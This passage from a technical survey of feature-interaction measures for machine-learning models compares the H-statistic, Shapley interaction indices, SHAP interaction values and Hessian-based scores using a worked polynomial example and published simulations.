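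The filter would not help with the worked example, though, because all five features interact with something and would pass a low threshold. Their one-against-all scores are 0.035 for features 1 and 2, 0.088 for features 3 and 4, and 0.079 for feature 5. H² would still rank (3,4) above (1,2). The procedure's three-feature version does recover the interaction that the pairwise scores miss. It subtracts all the pairwise and single-feature effects and gives (3,4,5) a score of 9/10.

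Friedman and Popescu also wanted analysts to compare H with the values it takes when no interaction exists. The analyst fits an additive model, creates artificial outcomes by adding shuffled residuals to its predictions, retrains the full model on these outcomes and recomputes H. Repeating this many times shows how large H gets by chance. Gao and Sun tried this with 100 refits and a normal approximation, on data with 50 features and three true interactions. The procedure returned 74 pairs, which included all three true interactions, but more than 95% of the pairs were false. Again, they had not filtered the features first.

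Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) had already dropped the division in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*. They use the square root of the energy, which is in the units of the model's output. For (1,2) and (3,4), this gives 2 and 1, the sizes of the coefficients of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. They trained a random forest on 1,000 simulated observations with one true interaction and five irrelevant features. The normalised statistic showed many strong interactions among the irrelevant features, and most of these disappeared without the denominator. *vivid* (2022), which describes their software, recommends the unnormalised version for this reason. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banking, also notes that H can be high for two irrelevant variables, and advises readers to check it against the two-feature plot.

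That check is useful for the unnormalised score too. When Inglis and colleagues made two features correlate at about 0.92, the forest showed a moderate interaction between them that was not in the function that generated the data. In a model of cervical cancer risk, the number of sexual partners and the number of sexually transmitted diseases had a moderate unnormalised score, but their surface looked flat.

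People also misread H² as a share of the model's total variance, when it is a share of the variation of the pair's own surface. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports H values between 0.04 and 0.18 for the six pairs of features in a neural network, and concludes that interactions account for less than 5% of the prediction variance. The mistake is fairly harmless here, because with independent features a pair's surface cannot vary more than the predictions do. H² is then an upper limit on the pair's share of the total variance, and the six squared values add up to less than 9%. The error can be much larger when H² is high. In the worked example, (3,4) has H² = 1 but accounts for less than 1% of the variance of f. Low pairwise values also cannot rule out interactions among three or more features.

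### Main effects, correlation and SHAP interaction values

In *REPID*, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) showed the effect of the division using only relevant features. They simulated four features between −1 and 1, with an outcome equal to the sum of the features plus x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ and some noise. They fitted a linear model with exactly these terms, so model error had almost no effect. Over 30 repetitions, they compared how strongly x₂ interacts with x₁ and with x₃.

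Their comparison included a global score built from SHAP interaction values. For each pair of features, it sums the absolute interaction values over many predictions and divides by the total for all pairs that contain x₂. In the table, the H² values follow from the formulas (the 0.07 is approximate), and the verdicts come from Herbinger and colleagues.

| Change to the simulation | H² for (1,2) | H² for (2,3) | Ranking by H | Ranking by SHAP |
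|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 | Correct | Correct |
| Main effect of x₁ cut from 1 to 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | Wrong | Correct |
| All main effects 0.1, coefficient of x₁x₂ doubled | 0.99 | 0.94 | Wrong | Correct |
| x₁ and x₂ correlated at 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.14 | Wrong | Wrong |

In the third row, the energy of (1,2) is four times that of (2,3), but both H² values are close to 1 because the main effects are so small, and the simulation did not distinguish them. An index by Greenwell and others, which measures how much the spread of one feature's curve changes with the value of the other, made the opposite error to H when the main effect of x₁ fell. REPID's score, computed by splitting the data into regions where a feature has similar effects, ranked the pairs correctly every time.

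Herbinger and colleagues also report a more complex simulation with ten features, in which H usually detected no interaction between x₁ and x₂ in an additive model with the correct interaction terms. They suggest that the large main effect of x₁ may be the reason, but the formula points to a different one. These two features interact only through a term that equals 2x₃ when both are positive and 0 otherwise. Since x₃ averages to zero, so does the interaction, and Δ would be zero even if x₁ had no main effect. Energy would miss this pair too. For a feature with no influence on the outcome, H was sometimes high, especially in a support vector machine, as expected with nearly flat surfaces.

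SHAP interaction values avoid the problem with main effects because they subtract them and never divide by them. For a model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ whose features have mean zero, Herbinger and colleagues derive the value

½β₁₂(x₁x₂ + E[x₁x₂]).

Neither β₁ nor β₂ appears in the SHAP interaction value. If the features are independent, E[x₁x₂] is zero and the value is half of the interaction term. A positive correlation makes E[x₁x₂] positive. In the simulation, it raised the SHAP score for (1,2) above that for (2,3), although the two interaction coefficients were equal. It also lowered H, because the main effects of x₁ and x₂ then tend to move together, which increases the variation in the denominator.

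## Shapley interaction indices and how they share out higher-order effects

SHAP interaction values belong to a family of scores from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff that several players produce together. In a model, the players are the features and the payoff is a single prediction. A coalition is a set S of features that keep their actual values, and its value v(S) is the output F_S(x) from functional ANOVA. This output depends on what replaces the absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of replacement as often the most consequential one in Shapley methods.

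The worked example is f = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 3x₃x₄x₅, evaluated at the input where every feature is +1 and averaged over the absent features. Any term with an absent feature averages to zero, so v({1}) = 10, v({1,2}) = 12, v({3,4}) = 1, v({3,5}) = 0 and v({3,4,5}) = 4. All five features together give 16.

As Fumagalli and colleagues prove, the functional ANOVA component of a group S at the input is also its pure interaction coefficient, the part of v(S) that no smaller group accounts for:

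a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every T contained in S.

The coefficient for {3,4,5} is the value of the whole group minus the values of its three pairs, 4 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 3, since features 3, 4 and 5 alone and the empty coalition are worth nothing. The other nonzero coefficients are 10 for {1}, 2 for {1,2} and 1 for {3,4}.

The coefficients describe the game completely, because the value of a coalition is the sum of the coefficients of all groups inside it. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) explains this for functions that are linear in each feature separately. A game with 20 features has more than a million coefficients, so most explanations summarize them. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the features in its group, which gives 11, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1 for the five features here.

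An interaction index scores groups of features as well as single features, up to a maximum group size called its order. An index of order 2 has no score for the group {3,4,5}, so it distributes that group's coefficient, which is 3, among pairs and single features. Indices differ in how they distribute it.

### Averaging over the other features present

Features 3 and 4 interact with strength 1 if feature 5 is absent and strength 4 if it is present. Features 1 and 2 interact with strength 2 whatever else is present. The indices average these strengths over coalitions of the other features but weight the coalitions differently.

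Grabisch and Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999. To compute it for (3,4), we treat the two features as one player, put all players in random order, and average the interaction measured when only the players before the pair are present. Feature 5 comes before the pair half the time, so the score is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposed the Shapley–Taylor index, which keeps the two features separate in the random order and includes only the features that come before both. Feature 5 comes before both 3 and 4 in a third of the orders, so the score at order 2 is (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·4 = 2.

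*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead starts from the best approximation of the game by low-order terms, but its second-order pair scores are also weighted averages over coalitions. The score for (3,4) is 2.5. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) introduces the fourth index, n-Shapley values. This index uses the Shapley interaction index for groups of the maximum size n and adjusts the scores of smaller groups, so its pair scores at n = 2 are the same as those of the Shapley interaction index.

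To compare the weights, suppose each of the other features is present with probability p. The expected interaction of (3,4) is 1 + 3p. The Shapley interaction index averages this over p from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Shapley–Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − p), which gives more weight to small coalitions, and Faith-Shap uses 6p(1 − p), which gives more weight to middle-sized ones. The weighted average of p is 1/2 for the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap, and 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor.

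A four-way term contributes to a pair's interaction only when the other two features are present, which has probability p². The average of p² is 1/3 for the Shapley interaction index, 3/10 for Faith-Shap and 1/6 for Shapley–Taylor. A four-way term with coefficient m therefore adds m/3, 3m/10 or m/6, respectively, to the score of each pair of its features.

| Pair score | Share of a k-way coefficient | k = 3 | k = 4 | (1,2) | (3,4) | (3,5) |
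|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 2/(k(k − 1)) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index; n-Shapley values, n = 2 | 1/(k − 1) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 6/(k(k + 1)) | 1/2 | 3/10 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

These shares follow from the published formulas. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive 1/(k − 1) for the Shapley interaction index and one over the number of pairs in the group for their own index. Tsai and colleagues' general expression reduces at order 2 to ½ · C(k − 1, 2)/C(k + 1, 4) = 6/(k(k + 1)), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n.

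The pure coefficients rank (1,2) above (3,4), Shapley–Taylor ties them, and the other indices rank (3,4) first. All of them give (1,2) the same value because neither feature belongs to a larger group with a nonzero coefficient. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap can also rank pairs differently once the model has four-way terms. If such a term has coefficient 30, each of its pairs receives 10 under the Shapley interaction index and 9 under Faith-Shap. A separate pair with a pure coefficient of 9.5 would rank below those pairs under the Shapley interaction index and above them under Faith-Shap.

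### Why the axioms conflict

Game theorists justify such indices by axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet. Four of them carry over from the Shapley value:

- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of their scores.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features get the same scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output has no interactions.
- Efficiency: the scores of all groups add up to the prediction minus the reference output.

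For single features, only the Shapley value meets all four. For pairs, many indices do. Consider a game whose only nonzero coefficient is 1, for a group of three features. By symmetry, each feature gets the same score s and each pair the same score q. By efficiency, 3s + 3q = 1. Every choice of s satisfies this equation with a suitable q, so a fifth condition has to settle the matter:

| Index at order 2 | Each feature (s) | Each pair (q) | Total |
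|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

Shapley–Taylor adds the interaction distribution axiom, under which a coefficient from a larger group contributes nothing to groups below the maximum size. At order 2, single features get nothing from the three-way term, so s = 0 and each pair gets a third of it.

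Faith-Shap instead chooses scores whose totals approximate the value of every coalition as closely as possible. The total for a coalition S is the sum of the scores of all features and pairs inside it. Faith-Shap minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between these totals and v(S), while requiring the totals for the empty and full coalitions to be exact. In the three-way game, coalitions of one or two features are worth 0, and their totals are s and 2s + q. Since q = 1/3 − s, the second total equals s + 1/3. With equal weights, s² + (s + 1/3)² is smallest at s = −1/6. The score is negative because the approximation error is spread evenly over the smaller coalitions, not because any feature is harmful.

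The Shapley interaction index satisfies a recursive axiom instead of efficiency. The axiom requires the interaction of two features to equal one feature's score when the other is always present minus its score when the other is absent. In the three-way game, this is 1/2 − 0. The single-feature scores are ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole prediction, so efficiency would require the pair scores to add up to zero. In the worked example, the Shapley values sum to 16 and the pair scores sum to 7.5.

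The extra conditions are incompatible because they require s to be 0, −1/6 and 1/3 in the same game. An analyst who wants efficiency has to give up the recursive axiom and then choose between the interaction distribution axiom and the best approximation.

n-Shapley values restore efficiency by changing the single-feature scores. At n = 2, half of a feature's pair scores come off its Shapley value. For larger n, Bordt and von Luxburg add corrections whose weights are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins −1/2, 1/6 after its first term of 1. In the worked example:

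| Group | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| {3} | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| {1,2} | – | 2 | 2 |
| {3,4} | – | 2.5 | 1 |
| {3,5} | – | 1.5 | 0 |
| {3,4,5} | – | – | 3 |

At n = 3, the scores equal the pure coefficients because f has no interactions among more than three features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all recover a function's components when the order of the index is at least the size of the function's largest interaction. The Shapley interaction index does not depend on the chosen order, so its score for (3,4) is still 2.5.

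Raising the order from 2 to 3 therefore moves (3,4) from first place to second under two indices, and from a tie to second place under Shapley–Taylor, even though the model and the prediction stay the same. Real models may need much higher orders before the scores settle. Bordt and von Luxburg explained a random forest that predicts income from census data and found very high degrees of interaction. With a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same task, the usual Shapley values for age scattered around a curve. The scatter shrank as the order rose and disappeared at n = 10, the number of features.

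### SHAP interaction values for trees

The SHAP interaction values that Lundberg and others developed for tree models are n-Shapley values at n = 2. They are usually shown in a square table with a row and a column for each feature. Each pair's Shapley interaction index is split equally between two cells, which explains the factor ½ in the formula from Herbinger and colleagues. Each diagonal cell holds what remains of the feature's Shapley value after subtracting the other cells in its row, and this remainder is called the "main effect".

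In the worked example, the two cells for (1,2) contain 1 each, and the two for (3,4) contain 1.25 each. Feature 3 has −0.5 on the diagonal, 1.25 with feature 4 and 0.75 with feature 5, which add up to its Shapley value of 1.5. The halving does not affect the ranking of pairs, but a single cell will differ by a factor of two from the score in another implementation of the index.

The diagonal is easy to misread. Feature 3 has no effect of its own in f, yet its "main effect" is −0.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the index with a similar example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. They expect each feature to have a main effect of 1, but subtracting half the pair scores from the Shapley values gives a smaller number when c is positive. They report 1 − c/3, but their own formula gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6, so the main effect turns negative when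 c exceeds 6, not 3. Their objection still holds, because a large enough c gives a feature a negative main effect even though its own term is positive.

*How do features act in an individual prediction* notes that SHAP interaction values can be computed exactly for tree ensembles. "Exact" means that the Shapley interaction index is computed without sampling error, but the index still contains shares of higher-order terms.

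### From one prediction to a global ranking

So far the scores describe one input. Analysts often turn them into a global ranking by averaging absolute values over many predictions. For an arbitrary input in the worked example, the Shapley interaction index gives

(1,2): 2x₁x₂  
(3,4): x₃x₄(1 + 1.5x₅)

The first has absolute value 2 everywhere. The second has absolute value 2.5 when x₅ = +1 and 0.5 when x₅ = −1, for an average of 1.5. So (3,4) ranks first for half the inputs, including the one explained above, but (1,2) ranks first on average.

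| Pair | Absolute score, x₅ = +1 | Absolute score, x₅ = −1 | Mean absolute score | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (3,4) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| (3,5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (4,5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Faith-Shap gives the same table because f has no four-way terms. Shapley–Taylor gives (3,4) an absolute score of 2 or 0, which averages to 1, so it no longer ties (1,2) with (3,4) either.

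The mean absolute score is the same for (3,4) and (3,5), although only (3,4) has a term of its own. For x₃x₄(a + bx₅), the average of |a + b| and |a − b| is the larger of |a| and |b|. Here b is 1.5, so a, the coefficient of x₃x₄, could be anything between −1.5 and 1.5 without changing the average. The root mean square separates the two pairs. Averaging the signed scores would be worse than either, because every pair in this example would get zero.

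A report that ranks pairs by SHAP interaction values therefore needs to state whether the ranking is for one prediction or many and, if many, how it averaged the scores.

### The case for each index

The recursive axiom gives the Shapley interaction index a clear meaning. For a pair of features, the index is the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other goes from absent to always present. One objection is that the index inflates interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that for a product of k features with coefficient 1, the index's pairwise scores add up to k/2, while Shapley–Taylor's add up to 1. The inflation depends on the number of features in the product, so no single correction factor removes it.

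They also consider the majority function, which is 1 when at least half of the features are present. With three features, the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair, although it takes two features to reach a majority. Two features interact with strength +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present, and these cancel in the average. Faith-Shap also gives zero to the pairs, but assigns 1/3 to each feature. Shapley–Taylor assigns 1/3 to each pair and zero to each single feature. All three divisions have some logic, and the Shapley–Taylor result matches the intuition that a majority depends on combining features.

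Shapley–Taylor's advantage is that scores for groups below the maximum size contain nothing from larger groups. The drawback is that scores for groups of the maximum size have to include all the remaining effects. Tsai and colleagues illustrate the problem with 11 people who each produce nothing alone. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus a loss r for every pair in the group. Tsai and colleagues argue that the interaction score of a pair should be close to −r.

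| Index at order 2 | Pair score, r = 0.1 | Pair score, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | −0.091 | −0.191 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 | −0.1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.1 | 0 |

The indices differ because they give different weights to the smallest coalitions. Two people interact with strength −r whenever at least two others are present. With one other person present, the strength is −1 − r, and with nobody else it is 2 − r, because two people can do what neither could do alone. The last case gets a weight of 4.5% under Faith-Shap, 10% under the Shapley interaction index and 18% under Shapley–Taylor. Whether −r is the right answer depends on how much the rule about lone workers should count. That rule matters little in a group of 11 but determines the result in a group of two.

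In Tsai and colleagues' second example, a family builds wind turbines with increasing returns as more members join, so the researchers expect a positive interaction. Faith-Shap gives 0.07, but the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12 and Shapley–Taylor gives −0.29. The first turbine costs nothing to build, so each member alone is worth 3 units, and these individual scores add up to more than the value of the full group. Under Shapley–Taylor, the pair scores have to be negative to bring the total down to that value.

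These examples illustrate what the weights do, but each team chose games that suit its own index, so the examples cannot show which index best fits an ordinary trained model.

Faith-Shap's other advantage is that an analyst can estimate it by regression. Tsai and colleagues explained a language model's sentiment scores for texts of 15 words. To reach the same average squared error, Faith-Shap needed 887 model evaluations, Shapley–Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. They estimated Faith-Shap by penalised regression and the other two by sampling random orders, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the index from that of the estimator.

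Approximation can also change a ranking. Heidari and colleagues replace the model with a surrogate whose Shapley interaction index they can compute quickly. If every coalition value of the surrogate is within ε of the true one, a pair score can be off by up to 4ε, because it combines four coalition values. In the worked example, (3,4) leads (1,2) by 0.5. Errors in both scores can change that gap by up to 8ε, so the order is guaranteed only if ε is below 1/16, or about 0.4% of the prediction.

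### Whether a pair score should include larger groups

All of these indices include higher-order effects in lower-order scores when their order is lower than that of the largest interaction in the model. The Shapley interaction index gives (3,4) a score of 2.5, but 1.5 of that comes from a term that also needs feature 5. Calling the whole 2.5 a pairwise interaction is misleading, because the pair would get the same score in a model with 2.5x₃x₄ and no three-way term.

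Pure coefficients avoid this problem, but they can miss interactions. The pair (3,5) has a pure coefficient of 0 even though the two features interact through the three-way term. A pure coefficient also describes a pair only when every other feature is absent, so it is especially sensitive to the reference values.

Fumagalli and colleagues let the user choose how much of the higher-order effects to count. They distinguish pure effects, partial effects, which include a share of the effects of larger groups, and full effects, which are measured with all other features present. The Shapley interaction index gives the partial effect. The pure, partial and full effects are 1, 2.5 and 4 for (3,4), and 0, 1.5 and 3 for (3,5). For (1,2), all three are 2. A user who chooses full effects would rank (1,2) last of the four interacting pairs.

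The choice also affects how people read real models. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a sentiment model's score for "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect on its own and a positive Shapley value. Second-order n-Shapley values showed strong positive interactions of "but" with "bad" and with "enjoyable". This fits the sentence, where "but" marks a turn from criticism to praise. These pair scores may still include contributions from longer combinations of words, which a second-order explanation cannot separate.

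Partial scores are reasonable for deciding which pairs to examine, since they reflect a pair's behaviour across many coalitions, but they are weaker evidence for a claim about the pair alone. Before making such a claim, an analyst can compute third-order scores and check whether the pair's score changes. In the worked example, it drops from 2.5 to 1, and the three-way group gets a score of 3. With 50 features, however, this means scoring 19,600 triples in addition to the 1,225 pairs, and if the model has four-way terms, some effects will still be mixed together.

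## Hessian-based scores: at a point, along a path, over the data

Shapley indices compare a model's outputs with features present and absent, whereas Hessian-based scores use derivatives, which neural-network software can compute for many pairs of features at once. The Hessian of a model f is the matrix of its second derivatives for every pair of features. An off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, is the rate at which the slope of f in xᵢ changes as xⱼ increases.

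### What a mixed derivative measures

Suppose features 1 and 2 do not interact, so f(x) = g(all features except x₁) + h(all features except x₂). Differentiating with respect to x₁ removes g, and differentiating the result with respect to x₂ removes h. The mixed derivative is therefore zero everywhere, so a nonzero value at any point proves that the features interact.

Its size is harder to interpret. Hold the other features fixed and let x₁ move from a to a′ and x₂ from b to b′. For a smooth function,

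f(a′,b′) − f(a′,b) − f(a,b′) + f(a,b) = ∫∫ H₁₂ dx₁ dx₂,

where the integral covers the rectangle between the four points. The left side is the interaction contrast, in units of the output. The mixed derivative is the contrast per unit of area, so it measures curvature at one place, and a large value over a tiny area contributes almost nothing. The function 0.01·sin(100x₁)·sin(100x₂) has a mixed derivative of 100 at the origin, yet its output never exceeds 0.01. The units of the features matter too. Recording vehicle age in months instead of years divides every mixed derivative that involves age by 12, which can change the ranking of pairs although the predictions stay the same.

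Hessian-based scores differ in where they evaluate the mixed derivative and how they combine the values. For the worked example, f = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 3x₃x₄x₅ with every feature at +1, the main variants give the following scores. The baseline input b is zero for every feature. The pair (4,5) always has the same score as (3,5).

| Score | Formula | (1,2) | (3,4) | (3,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
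| Hessian at the input | Hᵢⱼ(x) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫∫ st·Hᵢⱼ(b + st(x − b)) ds dt | 1 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Signed mean over the data | E[Hᵢⱼ(X)] | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean square over the data | E[Hᵢⱼ(X)²] | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The signed mean ranks (1,2) first, and the other three rank (3,4) first.

### At the input

The mixed derivative for (3,4) is 1 + 3x₅, which is 4 at this input but would be −2 if x₅ were −1. For a plain product such as 2x₁x₂, the mixed derivative equals the coefficient everywhere. For other interactions it changes from point to point, so *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) calls the Hessian a local measure.

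A local measure such as the Hessian can miss an interaction at every point in the data. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) illustrates this with a neural network for XOR, which is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. The network's output is flat around each of the four possible inputs and changes only between them, so the Hessian is zero at every input even though the interaction is as strong as it could be.

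The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ also computes XOR on binary inputs, and its mixed derivative is −2 everywhere. Two models can therefore agree on every allowed input and still get scores of 0 and −2. With binary or categorical features, a derivative depends on how the model behaves between the allowed values, where no data constrain it.

### Along a path from a baseline

Janizek and colleagues deal with flat regions by adding up derivatives between a baseline and the input. They build on Integrated Gradients, which scores a single feature as

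IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The Integrated Gradients score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients to it again to measure how much feature j contributes to that score. The formula in the table adds both orders, i then j and j then i, which are equal for smooth functions. For the XOR network, with both features on and a baseline of zero, the method correctly finds a negative interaction.

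In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) derive a simple rule for these integrals when the function is a polynomial. For a product of powers of features, measured from the baseline, let mᵢ be the exponent of feature i and M the sum of the exponents. Integrated Hessians gives each pair of features i and j a share 2mᵢmⱼ/M² of the term, and each single feature i a share mᵢ²/M². The single-feature scores are on the diagonal of the score table, and Janizek and colleagues interpret them as main effects.

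| Term | Value at the input | Each pair | Each single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x₁ | 10 | – | 10 |
| 2x₁x₂ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₃x₄ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3x₃x₄x₅ | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The pair (3,4) gets 0.5 from one term and 0.67 from the other, for a total of 1.17. But half of the pure product 2x₁x₂ is assigned to the diagonal, as "main effects" of two features that contribute nothing to this term unless both are present. Unequal exponents make the problem worse. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the pair gets 2% of the term and feature 1 gets 98%, even though the term is zero whenever x₂ is zero.

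Integrated Hessians satisfies the efficiency axiom, also called completeness, so its scores add up to f(x) − f(b). In the worked example, the diagonal scores sum to 12.5 and the pair scores to 3.5, totaling 16. The terms with more than one feature contribute 6 at this input, so the diagonal scores include 2.5 units of interaction. Completeness fixes the total but not how much of it is interaction. It is still useful as a numerical check. Janizek and colleagues approximate the integrals by sampling, and found that fewer than 300 sample points brought the sum close to f(x) − f(b).

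Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version that first assigns each single-feature and pairwise term in full to the group it belongs to, and applies Integrated Hessians only to terms with three or more features. In the worked example, (1,2) now gets 2 and (3,4) gets 1 + 0.67 = 1.67, which reverses the order of the two pairs. The scores still add up to 16. Two complete methods that use the same derivatives and the same baseline can therefore rank the same interactions differently.

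The choice of baseline can also reverse the order. With a baseline of −1 for every feature, the original method gives a score of 4 to pair (1,2) and 1.33 to pair (3,4). Janizek and colleagues also define Expected Hessians, which average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. In the worked example, this averaging gives the same pair scores as the zero baseline, because the function is linear in each feature and the features are independent with mean zero.

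### Over the data

Averaging the mixed derivative over the data gives a global score. It needs no baseline and, unlike a partial-dependence surface, uses only feature combinations that occur in the data. The derivative can be squared or left as is before averaging.

The signed mean for (3,5) is zero because positive and negative derivatives cancel, as described earlier for partial-dependence surfaces. Squaring the derivatives before averaging prevents this. In the worked example, the squared signed mean equals the interaction energy of the averaged surface, and the mean square equals the average of the interaction energies within each context. These equalities hold because f is linear in each feature and the features are ±1. In general, though, a mean squared derivative measures curvature, so a small but rapid ripple in the output can score higher than a large, gradual interaction.

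*Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) defines interaction strength for smooth functions as a mean squared derivative. The paper prints the exponent outside the brackets, as E[…]², which a programmer could easily read as the square of the mean. For (3,4), that reading would give 1 instead of 10.

A compromise is to average the Hessian within parts of the data. The 2019 work on Bayesian neural networks introduced the Group Expected Hessian, which the survey by Tsang and colleagues describes as clustering the Hessian over subregions of the input space. If the groups separated x₅ = +1 from x₅ = −1, their means for (3,4) would be 4 and −2, which would reveal the sign change. Bayesian networks have probability distributions over their weights, so the scores also come with a measure of uncertainty.

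### When the second derivative is zero almost everywhere

Many neural networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which makes the output piecewise linear. The second derivatives are zero within each linear piece and do not exist along the creases where pieces meet. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂) contains an interaction, since its contrast over the four inputs with values ±1 is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. Yet its mixed derivative is zero at almost every point, so averaging over more data does not reveal the interaction. Decision trees have the same problem because their output is piecewise constant.

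Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. They do not retrain the network. In support, they cite a proof by Dombrowski and others that the replacement hardly changes the outputs or the first-order attributions. Second derivatives are another matter, as the smoothed version of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) shows:

| β | Mixed derivative where x₁ + x₂ = 0 | Mixed derivative where x₁ + x₂ = 1 | Contrast over the ±1 inputs |
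|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.0005 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 25 | about 0 | 1.99 |
| ReLU itself | does not exist | 0 | 2 |

As the smoothed function gets closer to the original, its contrast approaches the correct value of 2, but the derivative grows without limit on the crease and shrinks to zero away from it. The derivative at a point therefore depends mainly on β and on the distance to the nearest crease.

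Integrating along a path often helps, because the integral includes the curvature wherever the path crosses a crease. It fails when the path runs along a crease. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that Integrated Gradients is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) between (0,0) and (1,1), where the two features are equal along the whole path. A ReLU network can compute this function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With SoftPlus in place of ReLU, Integrated Hessians gives the pair a score of −β/8. At β = 100, that is −12.5, while the true contrast is −1. Each feature also has a diagonal score of 6.75, so the three scores add up to exactly 1, the change in the output, and the smoothed output is within 0.007 of the original.

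Small values of β avoid such extremes and require less computation. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of sample points needed for a given accuracy grows no faster than β². But with a small β, the scores describe a network that differs more from the one in use. Enouen and Liu, among others, regard Integrated Hessians as inapplicable to ReLU networks. Training the network with a smooth activation would avoid the mismatch, but the scores would then explain a different model.

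Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, smooth the network's output instead of its individual neurons. They replace f(x) with its average over normally distributed noise δ around the input and take the Hessian of this averaged function. Averaging the Hessians of the original network would give zero, but a version of Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, expresses the smoothed Hessian through first derivatives alone:

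H = E[Σ⁻¹ δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The original network can supply these gradients without any change to its activations.

To test how evenly the two kinds of smoothing weight the area around a point, they trained a ReLU network on K·x₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the origin, SmoothHess was close to the average K, 2.5, except with very little noise. The SoftPlus Hessian almost never matched it at any β. But because positive and negative values partly cancel in this average, 2.5 hides the strong negative interaction in one quadrant.

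Torop and colleagues also tested how well each method's gradient and Hessian approximate the original network's outputs within a given distance of an input. SmoothHess with the matching gradient had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of image dataset, output and distance. For class scores on CIFAR-10 images at the smallest distance, its mean squared error was 0.00098, against 0.0021 for SoftPlus and 0.013 for the smoothed gradient without a Hessian.

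These results show that a smoothed Hessian can describe how the original network behaves in a neighbourhood, but individual pairs' scores may still be wrong, because errors in many small scores can offset one another. The score also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at the crease, it is 0.28 divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so it too grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks. However, an analyst can state the amount of smoothing as a distance between inputs, which is easier to justify than a value of β for SoftPlus.

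### ArchDetect: finite differences in two contexts

A finite difference avoids smoothing because it needs only the model's outputs. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use one in their detector, ArchDetect. For a given context, it takes the interaction contrast between the input x and the baseline b, divides by the distances the two features move, and squares the result:

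ω = [ contrast / (|xᵢ − bᵢ| · |xⱼ − bⱼ|) ]².

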